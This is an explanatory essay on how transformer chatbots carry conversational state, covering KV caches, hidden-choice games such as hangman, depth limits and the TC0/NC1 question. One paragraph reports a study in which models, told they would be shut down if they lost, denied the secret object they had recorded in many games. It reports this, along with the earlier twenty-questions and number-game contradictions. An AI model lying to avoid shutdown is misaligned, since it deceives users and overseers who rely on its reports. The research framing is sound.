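The cached activations may still represent something. You can calculate every entry in a table of logarithms from the definition, but each entry still represents a logarithm. Similarly, the cached values at "half past" might represent the fact that the booking is now for 7:30, even though the model could recompute them from Tom's messages.

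Another of Qasim and colleagues' experiments shows that the activations carry the content of the text. They ran a small model on a question about the capital of Australia and on another about the language spoken in France, then used activation patching to replace the residual stream in the France run with the one from the Australia run. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they patched, even though its input was about France. The design guarantees this result too, since the later layers have no other input. The experiment doesn't show whether the activations contain anything as organized as a conversational score.

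### An amnesiac with notes, or a memory that grows

People who explain transformers informally tend to describe them in one of two ways. Some compare the model to an amnesiac who wakes before every word, reads his notes, adds one word and forgets everything again. Others reply that the model carries its earlier work forward, because attention lets each new position use results computed at earlier positions.

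Nostalgebraist's blog post *information flow in transformers* gives a careful version of the second description. It describes the model as a program with one block of memory for each layer, and a cell in each block for every word. When the program handles a new word, it goes through the blocks in order. At each block, it writes what it has worked out so far into the new word's cell, then reads from that cell and all the earlier ones. These blocks are the keys and values. The computation is the same whether the program runs one word at a time and keeps the blocks, or runs on a whole text at once.

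A language model can accurately be described either as adding to a growing memory or as reprocessing the whole text for each new token. Let *x*ₜ be the *t*-th token and *c*ₜ the contents of the cache after *t* tokens. In the first description, the model adds to the previous cache, *c*ₜ = *F*(*c*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). In the second, it computes the cache from the full text, *c*ₜ = *G*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). Both give the same cache because a new token never changes an old entry.

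Comparing the model to an amnesiac who rereads his notes is misleading in two ways. A person who rereads his notes can interpret the first line differently in light of the last, whereas a transformer that processes the first line again computes the same vectors there as before. A full recomputation also repeats all the intermediate results at the earlier positions, and the new position can use them, so the model doesn't have to make sense of the raw words afresh for each new token.

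In a standard transformer the cache only grows as the conversation goes on, though calling it a memory carried forward suggests that the model revises it. In Gemma 3 4B each token adds 136 kilobytes, and Qasim and colleagues found that a 20-turn conversation took up more than 100 megabytes. A new position also can't use every earlier result from its first layer. If the model needed twenty layers to work out at "half past" that the booking had moved to 7:30, a later position can't read that conclusion until it has gone through about twenty layers itself.

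The critics' premise therefore needs rewording, because a transformer with a KV cache does carry information forward during a conversation. But it lacks a running summary that stays compact and replaces old entries with new ones.

### Beliefs and commitments

Sterken and Kirkpatrick complain that models lack persistent memory, which is a point about storage. Other critics say that a model has no persistent beliefs, which could mean two quite different things.

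A belief in the statistical sense is information relevant to what comes next, and it carries no obligations. If a forecasting program puts the chance of rain at 70% in the morning and 40% at noon, no one has broken a promise. But when a restaurant's chatbot tells Tom that he has a table for four at 7:30, the restaurant has made a commitment. If there is no table when he arrives, he can demand an explanation, and the restaurant has to honor the booking, withdraw it or make amends.

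If the critics mean statistical belief, they need experiments showing that models often fail to compute the right party size and time from the transcript. Persistence is irrelevant to belief in this sense.

The objection rests mainly on the idea of commitment. Speakers have to stand by what they said earlier or take it back, and a promise that lapsed at the end of every turn wouldn't be a promise. But a commitment can outlast the speaker's memory of making it. If a waiter takes a booking by phone and quits the same afternoon, the restaurant still owes the caller a table, because the booking is written down and the business is responsible for honoring it. A transcript can likewise record what a chatbot has said, so the critics also need to show that nobody is responsible for those statements.

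In many cases the company that runs the chatbot can take responsibility for what it says, as the restaurant does for its waiter. It is harder to say whether the chatbot itself could, because it isn't obvious what "the chatbot itself" is. Keeling and Street (2026) describe the philosopher Jonathan Birch's argument that there is no single continuous mind behind a character in a conversation, because several language models may take part in producing it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", a term meant to leave open whether they are real beliefs. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* defends the idea of a virtual entity by comparing it to an online shopping cart, which persists although it runs on many machines around the world.

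The comparison with a shopping cart makes it plausible that something persists from one turn to the next. But a shopping cart has no obligations, and something can persist without being answerable for what it says. Chalmers's virtual entity would therefore need more than persistence to make a promise.

Statelessness does help the critics in one respect. A person who is told "but you promised" may remember making no such promise. A model that finds a promise among the replies attributed to it has only its input and its weights to go on, so it may not be able to tell whether a developer wrote that promise.

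## Whether a model can keep a choice it has not written down

A system that reconstructs the state of a conversation from its history needs a complete history. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an animal so that he can guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person who says "OK, I've got one" has usually chosen an animal without naming it in the conversation. If the chatbot did the same, it couldn't recover the animal by rereading the transcript.

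Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot playing twenty questions never picks an object. It answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, so every object that fits them remains possible. They proposed a test in which the player gives up, asks what the object was, and has the chatbot generate its reply again. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that also fits all the answers. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions, in which nobody chooses an object at the start and the answers gradually determine one.

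Models sometimes answer inconsistently when asked to keep a number in mind. In a game reported in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, a user asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to reply only "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. If "lower" and "higher" described the guess rather than the number, any number from 61 to 69 would fit, though players normally mean the reverse. Gemini 3 Thinking made an unambiguous error. It chose 42 in its reasoning trace and correctly answered "lower" to 60, but it also answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. According to the paper, the trace was still in the model's input, so in this case the model had a record of its choice and didn't use it.

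### The hangman theorem

In hangman, a host thinks of a word, a player guesses letters, and the host shows where each letter occurs. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a chatbot can't host the game properly if it sees only the public conversation. Let *x*ₜ be the player's message in round *t*, *y*ₜ the reply, and *H*ₜ the public conversation through round *t*. They define four terms:

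- A public-only chat agent draws each reply *y*ₜ from a probability distribution π(· | *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), which depends only on the public conversation.
- In a private state interactive task, the agent privately chooses a secret *s* from a set *D* before the first round. The rules then determine the correct reply in each round, *R*(*s*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).
- An agent has hidden-state consistency if, for some fixed secret *s* in *D*, all its replies are correct.
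- It has public underdetermination if the conversation leaves at least one other secret possible until the rules themselves pin the secret down.

The theorem says that no public-only chat agent can guarantee both consistency and underdetermination if *D* has at least two members. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any public-only agent, and a player whose guesses leave at least two secrets possible after round *t* − 1.
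2. For some next message *x*ₜ, two of the remaining secrets, *s* and *s*′, require different replies.
3. Consistency requires the reply *R*(*s*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) if the secret is *s*, and *R*(*s*′, *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) if it is *s*′.
4. The public conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent draws its reply from the same distribution.
5. One distribution can't be certain to produce two different replies, so consistency fails for at least one of the secrets.

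For example, suppose the board shows "_ight" and the player guesses L. The host must fill in the blank if its word is "light" and count a miss if its word is "night", so a host that sees only the board can't determine the right response. Step 2 always holds in hangman, because two different words of the same length differ at some position, and the player can guess the letter that one of them has there.

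The proof goes wrong at step 5. Suppose an agent uses "planet" as the secret word in every game. It can reply from the public conversation alone, because it only has to compare each guess with "planet". It is consistent, because all its replies are correct for one fixed secret. It also has public underdetermination, because a player looking at six blanks can't tell which word it is. This contradicts the theorem, which rules out such an agent.

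The proof fails because it uses a stronger kind of consistency than the definition does. The definition requires replies that fit some fixed secret, but step 5 requires the agent to be right whichever of the remaining secrets is the true one. An agent that always hides "planet" only needs replies that fit "planet", because no other secret is ever the true one.

The word doesn't even have to be the same in every game. An agent could count the letters in the player's opening message and take the word at that position in a long list. The agent could work it out again on every turn, while a player who didn't know the rule wouldn't know the word.

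The proof therefore needs a further assumption, that the secret can vary while the public conversation stays the same. Suppose the host picks a secret *S* at random and keeps nothing that depends on the pick except its public replies. Its chance of replying correctly in round *t* is then at most

max over *y* of P(*R*(*S*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) = *y* | *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

If a model has only the public conversation to go on, its best chance of replying correctly is the probability of the most likely reply. If the word is equally likely to be "light" or "night", that chance is one half. A new random choice therefore can't persist unless something records it. The player need not be able to see or read the record, but the model must be able to access it on later turns.

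### Copying the game partway through

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether a host has a settled secret by copying a conversation partway through and continuing each copy differently. They used hangman and a diagnosis simulator, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and a medical trainee asks about symptoms. A simple program played the guesser. After four turns, it asked the model in one copy to reveal the secret, and in each of five others it asked whether the secret was a particular word or condition. All five candidates fitted the answers so far, and one was the secret the model had revealed. To pass, the model had to say yes to that one and no to the other four, without having given the secret away earlier.

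They ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and memory arrangement. The models were two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3, with sizes in billions of weights. In the basic arrangement the model saw only the public transcript, because the researchers deleted its reasoning traces after every turn. They also tried four existing memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS), which store notes on a conversation and retrieve the relevant ones. In other arrangements they kept all the reasoning traces or gave the model a private notepad. These are the percentages of games passed, with notepads that the model rewrites in full:

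| Task and model | Transcript only | Best of the four memory systems | All reasoning kept | Notepad, model decides when to update | Notepad, updated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 6 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 14 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 6 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 8 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 4 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
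| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 28 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

The memory systems hardly helped in hangman because they store what appears in the conversation, and the secret word never appeared there. In one game, Mem0's notes listed the letters the player had guessed and the number of lives, but no word. The notepads usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the reasoning traces. Even with a notepad updated every turn, Qwen3 32B still often revealed the condition in the diagnosis task.

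When asked to reveal its secret word, GPT-OSS 120B most often said "planet", and the 20B model most often said "python". A model that always chose the same word would pass this test without any memory. But GPT-OSS 120B passed only 12% of its hangman games from the transcript alone, so it didn't choose "planet" consistently enough to pass reliably.

In November 2025 the researchers also played hangman with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through their ordinary chat interfaces. According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini 3 first chose "galaxy". When asked whether the word contained an A, its reasoning gave the word as "jungle", and it answered no.

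### Choices that nobody made

Gemini made a choice and lost it, but a model that writes no reasoning trace may never have made one. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly select one of ten numbers or things and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation what it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things, even with random sampling turned off. The researchers interpreted this as drift in the model's internal belief.

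Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the question is itself new input. The answer shows what the model favors after reading the question, but doesn't establish that it had already chosen. He gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he then asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten. The text before that question was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state each time, and the differences between answers couldn't come from different earlier choices. The same reasoning explains why regenerating a reply works as a test in twenty questions.

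Shkolnikov then added a line to the models' instructions saying that their secret choice was option 8. They now gave about 99.9% of the answer probability to that option, and their answers almost stopped changing from turn to turn. When he let a model name an option at random and put its answer into the history, its later preference followed that answer about 99% of the time. These models can reliably use a recorded choice, but the instruction to choose secretly didn't produce one.

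Training can reduce the drift without adding any memory. Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its answers close to the one it gave when first asked, and the share of turns on which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%. The trained model has only the transcript as input, so it must have become better at reaching the same answer again. But its public answers still contradicted each other in every game.

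Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a test based on probabilities. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked, in separate trials, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a host always has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to one:

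P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Seven models never said yes to any number from 1 to 10, so their yes rates added up to zero. A total of one doesn't prove that a model has chosen a number, because a model that said yes at random a tenth of the time would also get it. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09. With less random sampling, it consistently favored the same number, saying yes to 7 about 90% of the time and almost never to any other. Its total rose to 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so the 1.09 was close to one by coincidence.

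A model can also contradict itself when it has a record of its choice. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. That rose only to 27.5% when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. It still contradicted itself in most games, although they regard the missing hidden state as the main bottleneck.

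### Whether an unwritten decision leaves a trace

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) tested ChatGPT Voice as the host of a game called Bulls-and-Cows. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, tells the player how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. They played five games on November 26, 2026, and the assistant contradicted itself by the seventh turn in all of them. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when they guessed it, the assistant said that only two digits were right. When they gave up and asked for the number, the assistant said in one game that it had forgotten, and in the other four it named a number that contradicted most of its answers.

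Kocakir and Ugurdag also describe a host that has no secret number but never contradicts itself. On every turn it picks a random number that fits all its earlier answers, scores the guess against it, and discards it. In simulations, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat this host, the same as with a host that had fixed a number at the start, so a player can't tell the two apart from how games turn out. But staying consistent this way is difficult, because even a host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games.

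They attribute the assistant's failures to the KV cache. If a model decides on a number without writing it as tokens, they argue, the decision "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware", because the cache is computed entirely from the tokens. The argument is correct for a random choice. The program's random draws affect only which token comes next, so two games with the same text have the same cached activations, apart from rounding error.

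The claim is too strong for other decisions. The cached values at "I've got one" might represent the number 7, just as those at "half past" might represent Tom's new booking time. But the model would then choose 7 in every game that opened with the same words.

The tokens can also record a choice without stating it. If the program randomly picks whether a reply begins with "Great" or "Okay", a model could in principle treat each opening as standing for a different number. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a chatbot could write the object it has chosen into the visible conversation in coded form. No model is reported to have done this on its own in these experiments.

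### Giving the model somewhere to write

Shanahan and colleagues also suggested that a chatbot could write the object in an internal monologue that the user doesn't see. A reasoning trace can serve as that monologue if the service keeps it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that the service discarded the reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini after each turn. With some models, OpenAI now lets developers keep the reasoning for later turns.

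Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude models including Opus from 4.5 on, Sonnet from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable models, but its service removes that reasoning for older models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, developers using Fable 5.2 can't edit the messages or instructions around a reasoning trace partway through a conversation. The company introduced this rule to stop other developers from training models on Claude's reasoning, but the rule also makes it harder to tamper with the context of a recorded choice.

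These policies apply to developers who build on the models, and a consumer app may work differently. Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation of whether ChatGPT Voice keeps its reasoning between turns. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes its choice there. When Baldelli and colleagues played hangman with GPT-5.1, it said it had a word without producing any reasoning trace.

A model can also deny a choice it has written down. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) made models state their secret object in a separate field of every reply. With nothing at stake, no model denied all the remaining candidates. When the instructions said that a model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%.

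For games, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that an ordinary program choose the secret number, store it and score the guesses, while the model handles the conversation. Before the first guess, the program would publish a hash, a fingerprint computed from the number and some random digits. The player couldn't work out the number from the hash, but could check at the end that the two matched.

### How much ordinary conversation depends on unspoken choices

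People usually have reasons for the choices they leave unsaid in conversation, unlike the choice of a secret number. Suppose there are two pizza places downstairs, and a chatbot in Mara's place suggests "the pizza place downstairs". Tom asks which one it means. If he has said that he hates noise and one of them is always packed, the chatbot can work out again that it should mean the quiet one. If nothing favors either, it may name one it didn't have in mind when it made the suggestion, or it may have had neither in mind. This rarely matters, since Tom hasn't acted on the suggestion yet. It would matter if the chatbot had already praised the terrace and only one place has one, but then it could use that remark in the transcript to identify the right place.

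Models can still fail to use what is in the transcript. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* describes a user telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. When the user asked about footwear, the model gave advice for a river bank, but when the user asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it answered that he very likely would. The paper presents this as a failure to keep an interpretation, but the model had already written "river bank" in its first answer. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

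An opinion that a model withholds is more like the word "planet". If its training and the conversation clearly favor one view, it can decline to give that view now and give the same one ten turns later. If they favor two views almost equally, a change in wording might change which one it gives. A model also keeps to a plan when there are good reasons for it. A negotiating chatbot has to remember its client's lowest acceptable price, but the client normally sets that price, and the developer can put it in instructions that the other side doesn't see.

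Simulating a patient is harder, because the student shouldn't be able to predict the condition and every answer has to fit it. Baldelli and colleagues point out that tutoring accounts for about a tenth of ChatGPT use. But most tutoring doesn't depend on an arbitrary secret. A tutor holding back the answer to an algebra problem can solve the problem again on the next turn.

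## Fixed depth and the tracking of changing facts

A model that rereads the conversation on every turn still has to work out which facts are current. Suppose Tom, Mara and Joan are planning an office party in a group chat that includes a chatbot. Tom is driving, Mara is bringing a cake and Joan is choosing the music. Three messages follow: "Tom and Mara, trade jobs", "Mara and Joan, trade jobs" and "Joan and Tom, trade jobs". The driving passes from Tom to Mara, then to Joan, then back to Tom. None of these messages mentions driving, so the chatbot has to follow the trades to work out who is driving, rather than look for the latest message that mentions it.

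### Running out of layers

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind argue that the transformer's layout makes it bad at this. A layer's attention can read only what the layers below it have computed, at the current position and earlier ones. Suppose a model works out the result of the first trade in layer 1. It needs that result to work out the second trade, which therefore has to wait for layer 2, and the third has to wait for layer 3. If ℓₜ is the lowest layer that holds the state after *t* changes, then

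ℓₜ ≥ ℓₜ₋₁ + 1, and therefore ℓₙ ≥ *n*

A model with 40 layers could follow at most 40 trades this way, and fewer if each trade took several layers. Lower layers at later positions also can't use a result that first appears in a high layer. Mozer and colleagues give this as the reason the model lost track of which kind of bank Fred had driven to.

The relevant length is that of the longest chain of changes that depend on each other, and even a long conversation may contain only short chains. Mozer and colleagues point out that a model can store the parts of a state separately and update each on its own. In the hallway, Mara corrected the street once and replaced the restaurant once, and nobody changed the hour.

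### Combining changes in pairs

The limit of one change per layer applies only to a model that computes each state from the one before. Mozer and colleagues describe a faster method, using the example of parity, which is whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s.

Imagine that Mara and Tom are wavering between two restaurants. Each of their next eight messages either says "no, the other one", which counts as 1, or leaves the choice alone, which counts as 0. If the number of 1s is even, they end up with the restaurant they started with. A model can combine neighboring messages, then combine the results, with two 1s canceling each other out:

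| Layer | Messages covered by each result | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |

The final 0 means they are back at their first choice. Eight messages took three layers, sixteen would take four, and in general *n* messages take log₂ *n* layers, rounded up.

The same method works for trades, because a model can combine them before it knows who has which job. "Tom and Mara trade, then Mara and Joan trade" always means that Tom gets Mara's job, Mara gets Joan's and Joan gets Tom's. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a number of layers proportional to log *n* is enough to track any state with a finite number of possible values through *n* changes.

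This greatly weakens the depth argument for conversations of realistic length. The base-2 logarithm of 64,000 is about 16, so a model with several dozen layers has enough depth for 64,000 trades if it needs only one or two layers for each round of combining. But Mozer and colleagues note that the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

Training sometimes does find them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to follow sequences of rearrangements, and the models learned one of two algorithms. One combines neighboring rearrangements in stages, much as in the table. The other first determines whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then combines rearrangements in stages to choose among the rest.

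### What fixed depth rules out

Combining in pairs still takes more layers as the conversation grows, and a finished model has a fixed number of them. Complexity theorists have asked whether any method could handle inputs of every length with fixed depth. They study the question with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute a 0 or 1 from other 0s and 1s. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

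TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with the same depth for every input length *n* and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1, which makes it well suited to counting. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) uses an axiom about counting bits to characterize the functions that these circuits compute.

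NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve with simpler gates (AND, OR and NOT) that take at most two inputs each. These circuits have the same size limit, but their depth may grow in proportion to log *n*. The depth must grow if the output is to depend on all *n* inputs, because the output of a circuit of depth *d* built from two-input gates can depend on at most 2ᵈ inputs. Combining changes in pairs is a typical NC1 method. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true.

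Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers with a fixed number of layers, and numbers of at most about log *n* bits, can solve only problems in TC0. A layer mostly multiplies and adds numbers. A threshold circuit can do this in a fixed depth, even when attention adds up contributions from all *n* positions. A fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed total depth.

Swaps are hard to follow because any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a problem of following swaps among five things. Barrington proved this in 1986, as *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. A TC0 circuit can do the rewriting. If TC0 circuits, which have fixed depth, could also follow the swaps, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. If the classes are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow swaps among five people's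 jobs through sequences of every length.

The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different was still open in November 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) describes a central open problem, which is to find explicit problems that no polynomial-size TC0 circuit can solve. Solving it would be a step toward proving the conjecture. On November 24, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed Anthropic's new proof of a related conjecture about circuits that add and multiply in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He wrote that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

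Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that each model fails at some length, which could be fifty swaps or fifty million.

### Four kinds of change

Most changes in a conversation are easier to follow than swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), a paper from November, sorts the ways a state can change into four levels. The last column shows what transformers can do in theory at any length:

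| Kind of change | In a computer program | In a conversation | Transformers in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | Set *x* to 4 for good | "I'm allergic to nuts." | Can track it |
| Reassign | Set *x* to 4, later to 2 | "Let's make it the pizza place." | Can track some cases with limited precision, and all cases in an idealized form |
| Update from own value | Add 5 to *x* | "Two more people are coming." | Can track it in an idealized form |
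| Swap | Exchange *x* and *y* | "Tom and Mara, trade jobs." | Can't track it if TC0 and NC1 differ |

The levels come from Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem, which shows how to build any system with finitely many states as a cascade of basic components. A system's level depends on which components it needs. The idealized transformer in the table attends equally to all the positions that match best and ignores the rest, and its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text.

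Numerical precision matters even for reassignment, because attention has to favor the latest of several matching messages. One way is to give each position a slightly higher score than the one before, but with a fixed number of digits, the scores of neighboring positions in a long text would round to the same number.

Updates computed from a variable's own value stay within TC0 because a model can count them. Suppose a party is on a Monday and people postpone it five times by one day and three times by two. The total is 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11 days. Dividing 11 by 7 leaves a remainder of 4, so the party is now on a Friday. A model doesn't have to compute the day after each message, because the order of the postponements doesn't affect the result. The researchers proved that the idealized transformer can do this kind of arithmetic with any prime number as the divisor in eight layers, however long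 the text is.

The order of trades matters. If Tom and Mara trade before Mara and Joan do, Joan ends up driving, but in the reverse order, Mara does. Mathematicians can break every rearrangement of four or fewer things into stages that need only the kind of counting that works for postponements, but they can't do this for five or more, which is why Barrington's theorem needs five. The trades among Tom, Mara and Joan involve only three people, so they technically belong one level lower, with the postponements.

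Applying these levels to conversation is an inference from their definitions, not a finding of the paper. People's names, jobs and allergies are nearly always written once. Most of what enters common ground is also written once, but it is reassignable because speakers sometimes take things back. "Hill Street, not Mill Street" is a reassignment. If the hour and the minutes are separate entries, "make it half past" is also a reassignment, because it replaces only the minutes. "There" usually refers to the last suitable place mentioned, so it behaves like a variable that each new place overwrites.

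Questions under discussion can be nested. If Mara asks where to eat and Tom first wants to know who is coming, they settle his question before returning to hers. As long as people nest questions only a few deep, as they normally do, tracking them is no harder than tracking reassignments. "Two more people are coming", "half an hour later" and "the other one" all change a value based on what it was before. People also talk about swapping seats, shifts or jobs, but a chain of dozens of swaps among five or more people would be unusual in conversation.

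### What models can do in practice

The researchers built a test called StateBench, in which a model reads the starting values of 2 to 16 variables and a list of 8 to 64,000 changes, then has to identify the final values. For each problem with swaps, they made three matching problems by replacing the swaps with simpler changes at the same points, so that the levels differ in little else. They also wrote each problem in six styles, including computer code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms.

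The researchers first trained small models, with 275 million weights, only on these problems, with 8 to 256 changes in each. Some were transformers and others used Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design whose layers carry a running state from one token to the next. The researchers then tested existing models with 7 billion weights and four commercial ones: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

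| Kind of change | Small transformers trained on the task | Small Gated DeltaNet models trained on the task | Existing 7-billion-weight models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | Good at training lengths, unreliable beyond | Perfect up to 64,000 changes | Good | Strong |
| Reassign | Good at training lengths, unreliable beyond | Perfect up to 64,000 changes | About 90%, then falling with length | Strong |
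| Update from own value | Unreliable beyond training lengths | Perfect up to 64,000 changes | Not reliable | Chance level at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Swap | Not fully learned at any length | Perfect at training lengths, unreliable beyond | Chance level at all lengths | Chance level at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The order of difficulty matches the theory, but the details often differ. In theory a transformer can track facts that never change through a text of any length, yet the small transformers became unreliable at between one and about ten times the training length, depending on how they encoded position. Gated DeltaNet can in theory follow swaps indefinitely if its design permits negative eigenvalues (explained below), but the small models with that design did so only up to about ten times the training length.

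Idealized transformers can also handle updates that compute a variable's new value from its old one, so the TC0 limit doesn't explain why all four commercial models failed at such updates on long inputs. More likely, training hasn't given the models a method that works at those lengths.

Presentation style also affected the scores. The 7-billion-weight models did much better when a problem looked like a familiar long-context test, with "magic numbers" hidden in an essay, than when the same changes happened in a spreadsheet. The table gives these models' scores in whichever of the six styles suited them best.

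A typical StateBench problem has about 25 tokens per change, so a 10,000-token input contains roughly 400 changes. Few people could follow 400 swaps without writing anything down, and the researchers didn't test any people, so the scores don't show that models track changes worse than people do. The strong results on unchanging facts and reassignments matter more for conversation, because those two categories cover most of what Mara and Tom say to each other.

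The researchers also measured how often a mistake would matter by counting the steps at which a different value could change the final result. Such steps made up 8% of the median problem with reassignments, compared with 76% for updates from a variable's own value and 75% for swaps. A chatbot can misread an early suggestion for the restaurant without harm because the next suggestion replaces it, but if it misses a message saying that more people are coming, every later count will be wrong.

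### Writing the state down

A reasoning trace gets around the depth limit by turning a result from the upper layers into tokens. After the first trade at the office, a model could write "Tom cake, Mara driving, Joan music". The lowest layer receives that line as input, so the model can use all its layers for the next trade. If it writes such a line after every trade, it can follow as many trades as it has room to record in its context window.

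An ordinary reply can do the same job. If the chatbot answers the first message with "OK, Mara is driving now", it never has to look further back than that line to find the driver. People often confirm arrangements like this, so conversation tends to break long chains into short ones.

Mozer and colleagues accept that reasoning traces let transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't, but call this solution "a cop out" for the small inferences that people make automatically. They write that it is fine to talk to yourself when you are working on a calculus problem, but that it would be odd to need constant reminders of how two characters in a novel are related. They also object that a trace uses up computation and space in the context window. If a model wrote ten tokens after each of 1,000 trades, the notes alone would take up 10,000 tokens.

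Some of their own observations answer part of this objection. A transformer can often look up a fact instead of tracking it, so it doesn't need a trace to recall that two characters are sisters if the novel says so on page 3. It doesn't need a trace to combine changes in stages either. They also expect some readers to disagree with their view that a model should make these inferences silently.

Their criticism is also mostly about process rather than performance. People write things down too when a chain of changes gets long. A waiter taking orders from twelve people who keep changing their minds will use a notepad, and nobody would conclude from this that he can't follow a conversation.

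The objection has more force when a model needs a trace but doesn't write one. It may answer immediately because the question looks easy, as "Who is driving?" does. The StateBench paper doesn't report how much the commercial models reasoned before they answered, so it doesn't show whether writing out the values after every change would have helped them succeed.

### Designs that carry a state forward

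Engineers can also change the architecture so that a layer passes a running state from one position in the text to the next. These designs differ in whether they can follow swaps indefinitely and in how much of their training can run in parallel. An ordinary transformer trains quickly because it can process all positions of a training text at once.

| Design | Follows swaps indefinitely | Training |
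|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No, if TC0 and NC1 differ | Parallel |
| Looped transformer, which repeats some of its layers | No, if the number of repeats is fixed | Parallel, with more computation per token |
| Mamba, an early recurrent design | No, if TC0 and NC1 differ | Parallel |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Yes | Parallel |
| Hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention | Yes | Parallel |
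| Feedback from upper layers to lower ones at each token | Yes | One step at a time |

Mamba's place in the table shows that carrying a state forward isn't enough. The update also has to be flexible enough to represent the change. In Gated DeltaNet the state is a matrix **S**, a grid of numbers. Merrill and colleagues define its update for each new token as

**S**ₜ = **S**ₜ₋₁ αₜ(**I** − 2βₜ **k**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ) + **v**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ

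Here **I** is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, and **k**ₜ and **v**ₜ are a key and a value like those in attention. αₜ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, and βₜ controls how strongly it changes the part that matches the key. Both lie between 0 and 1.

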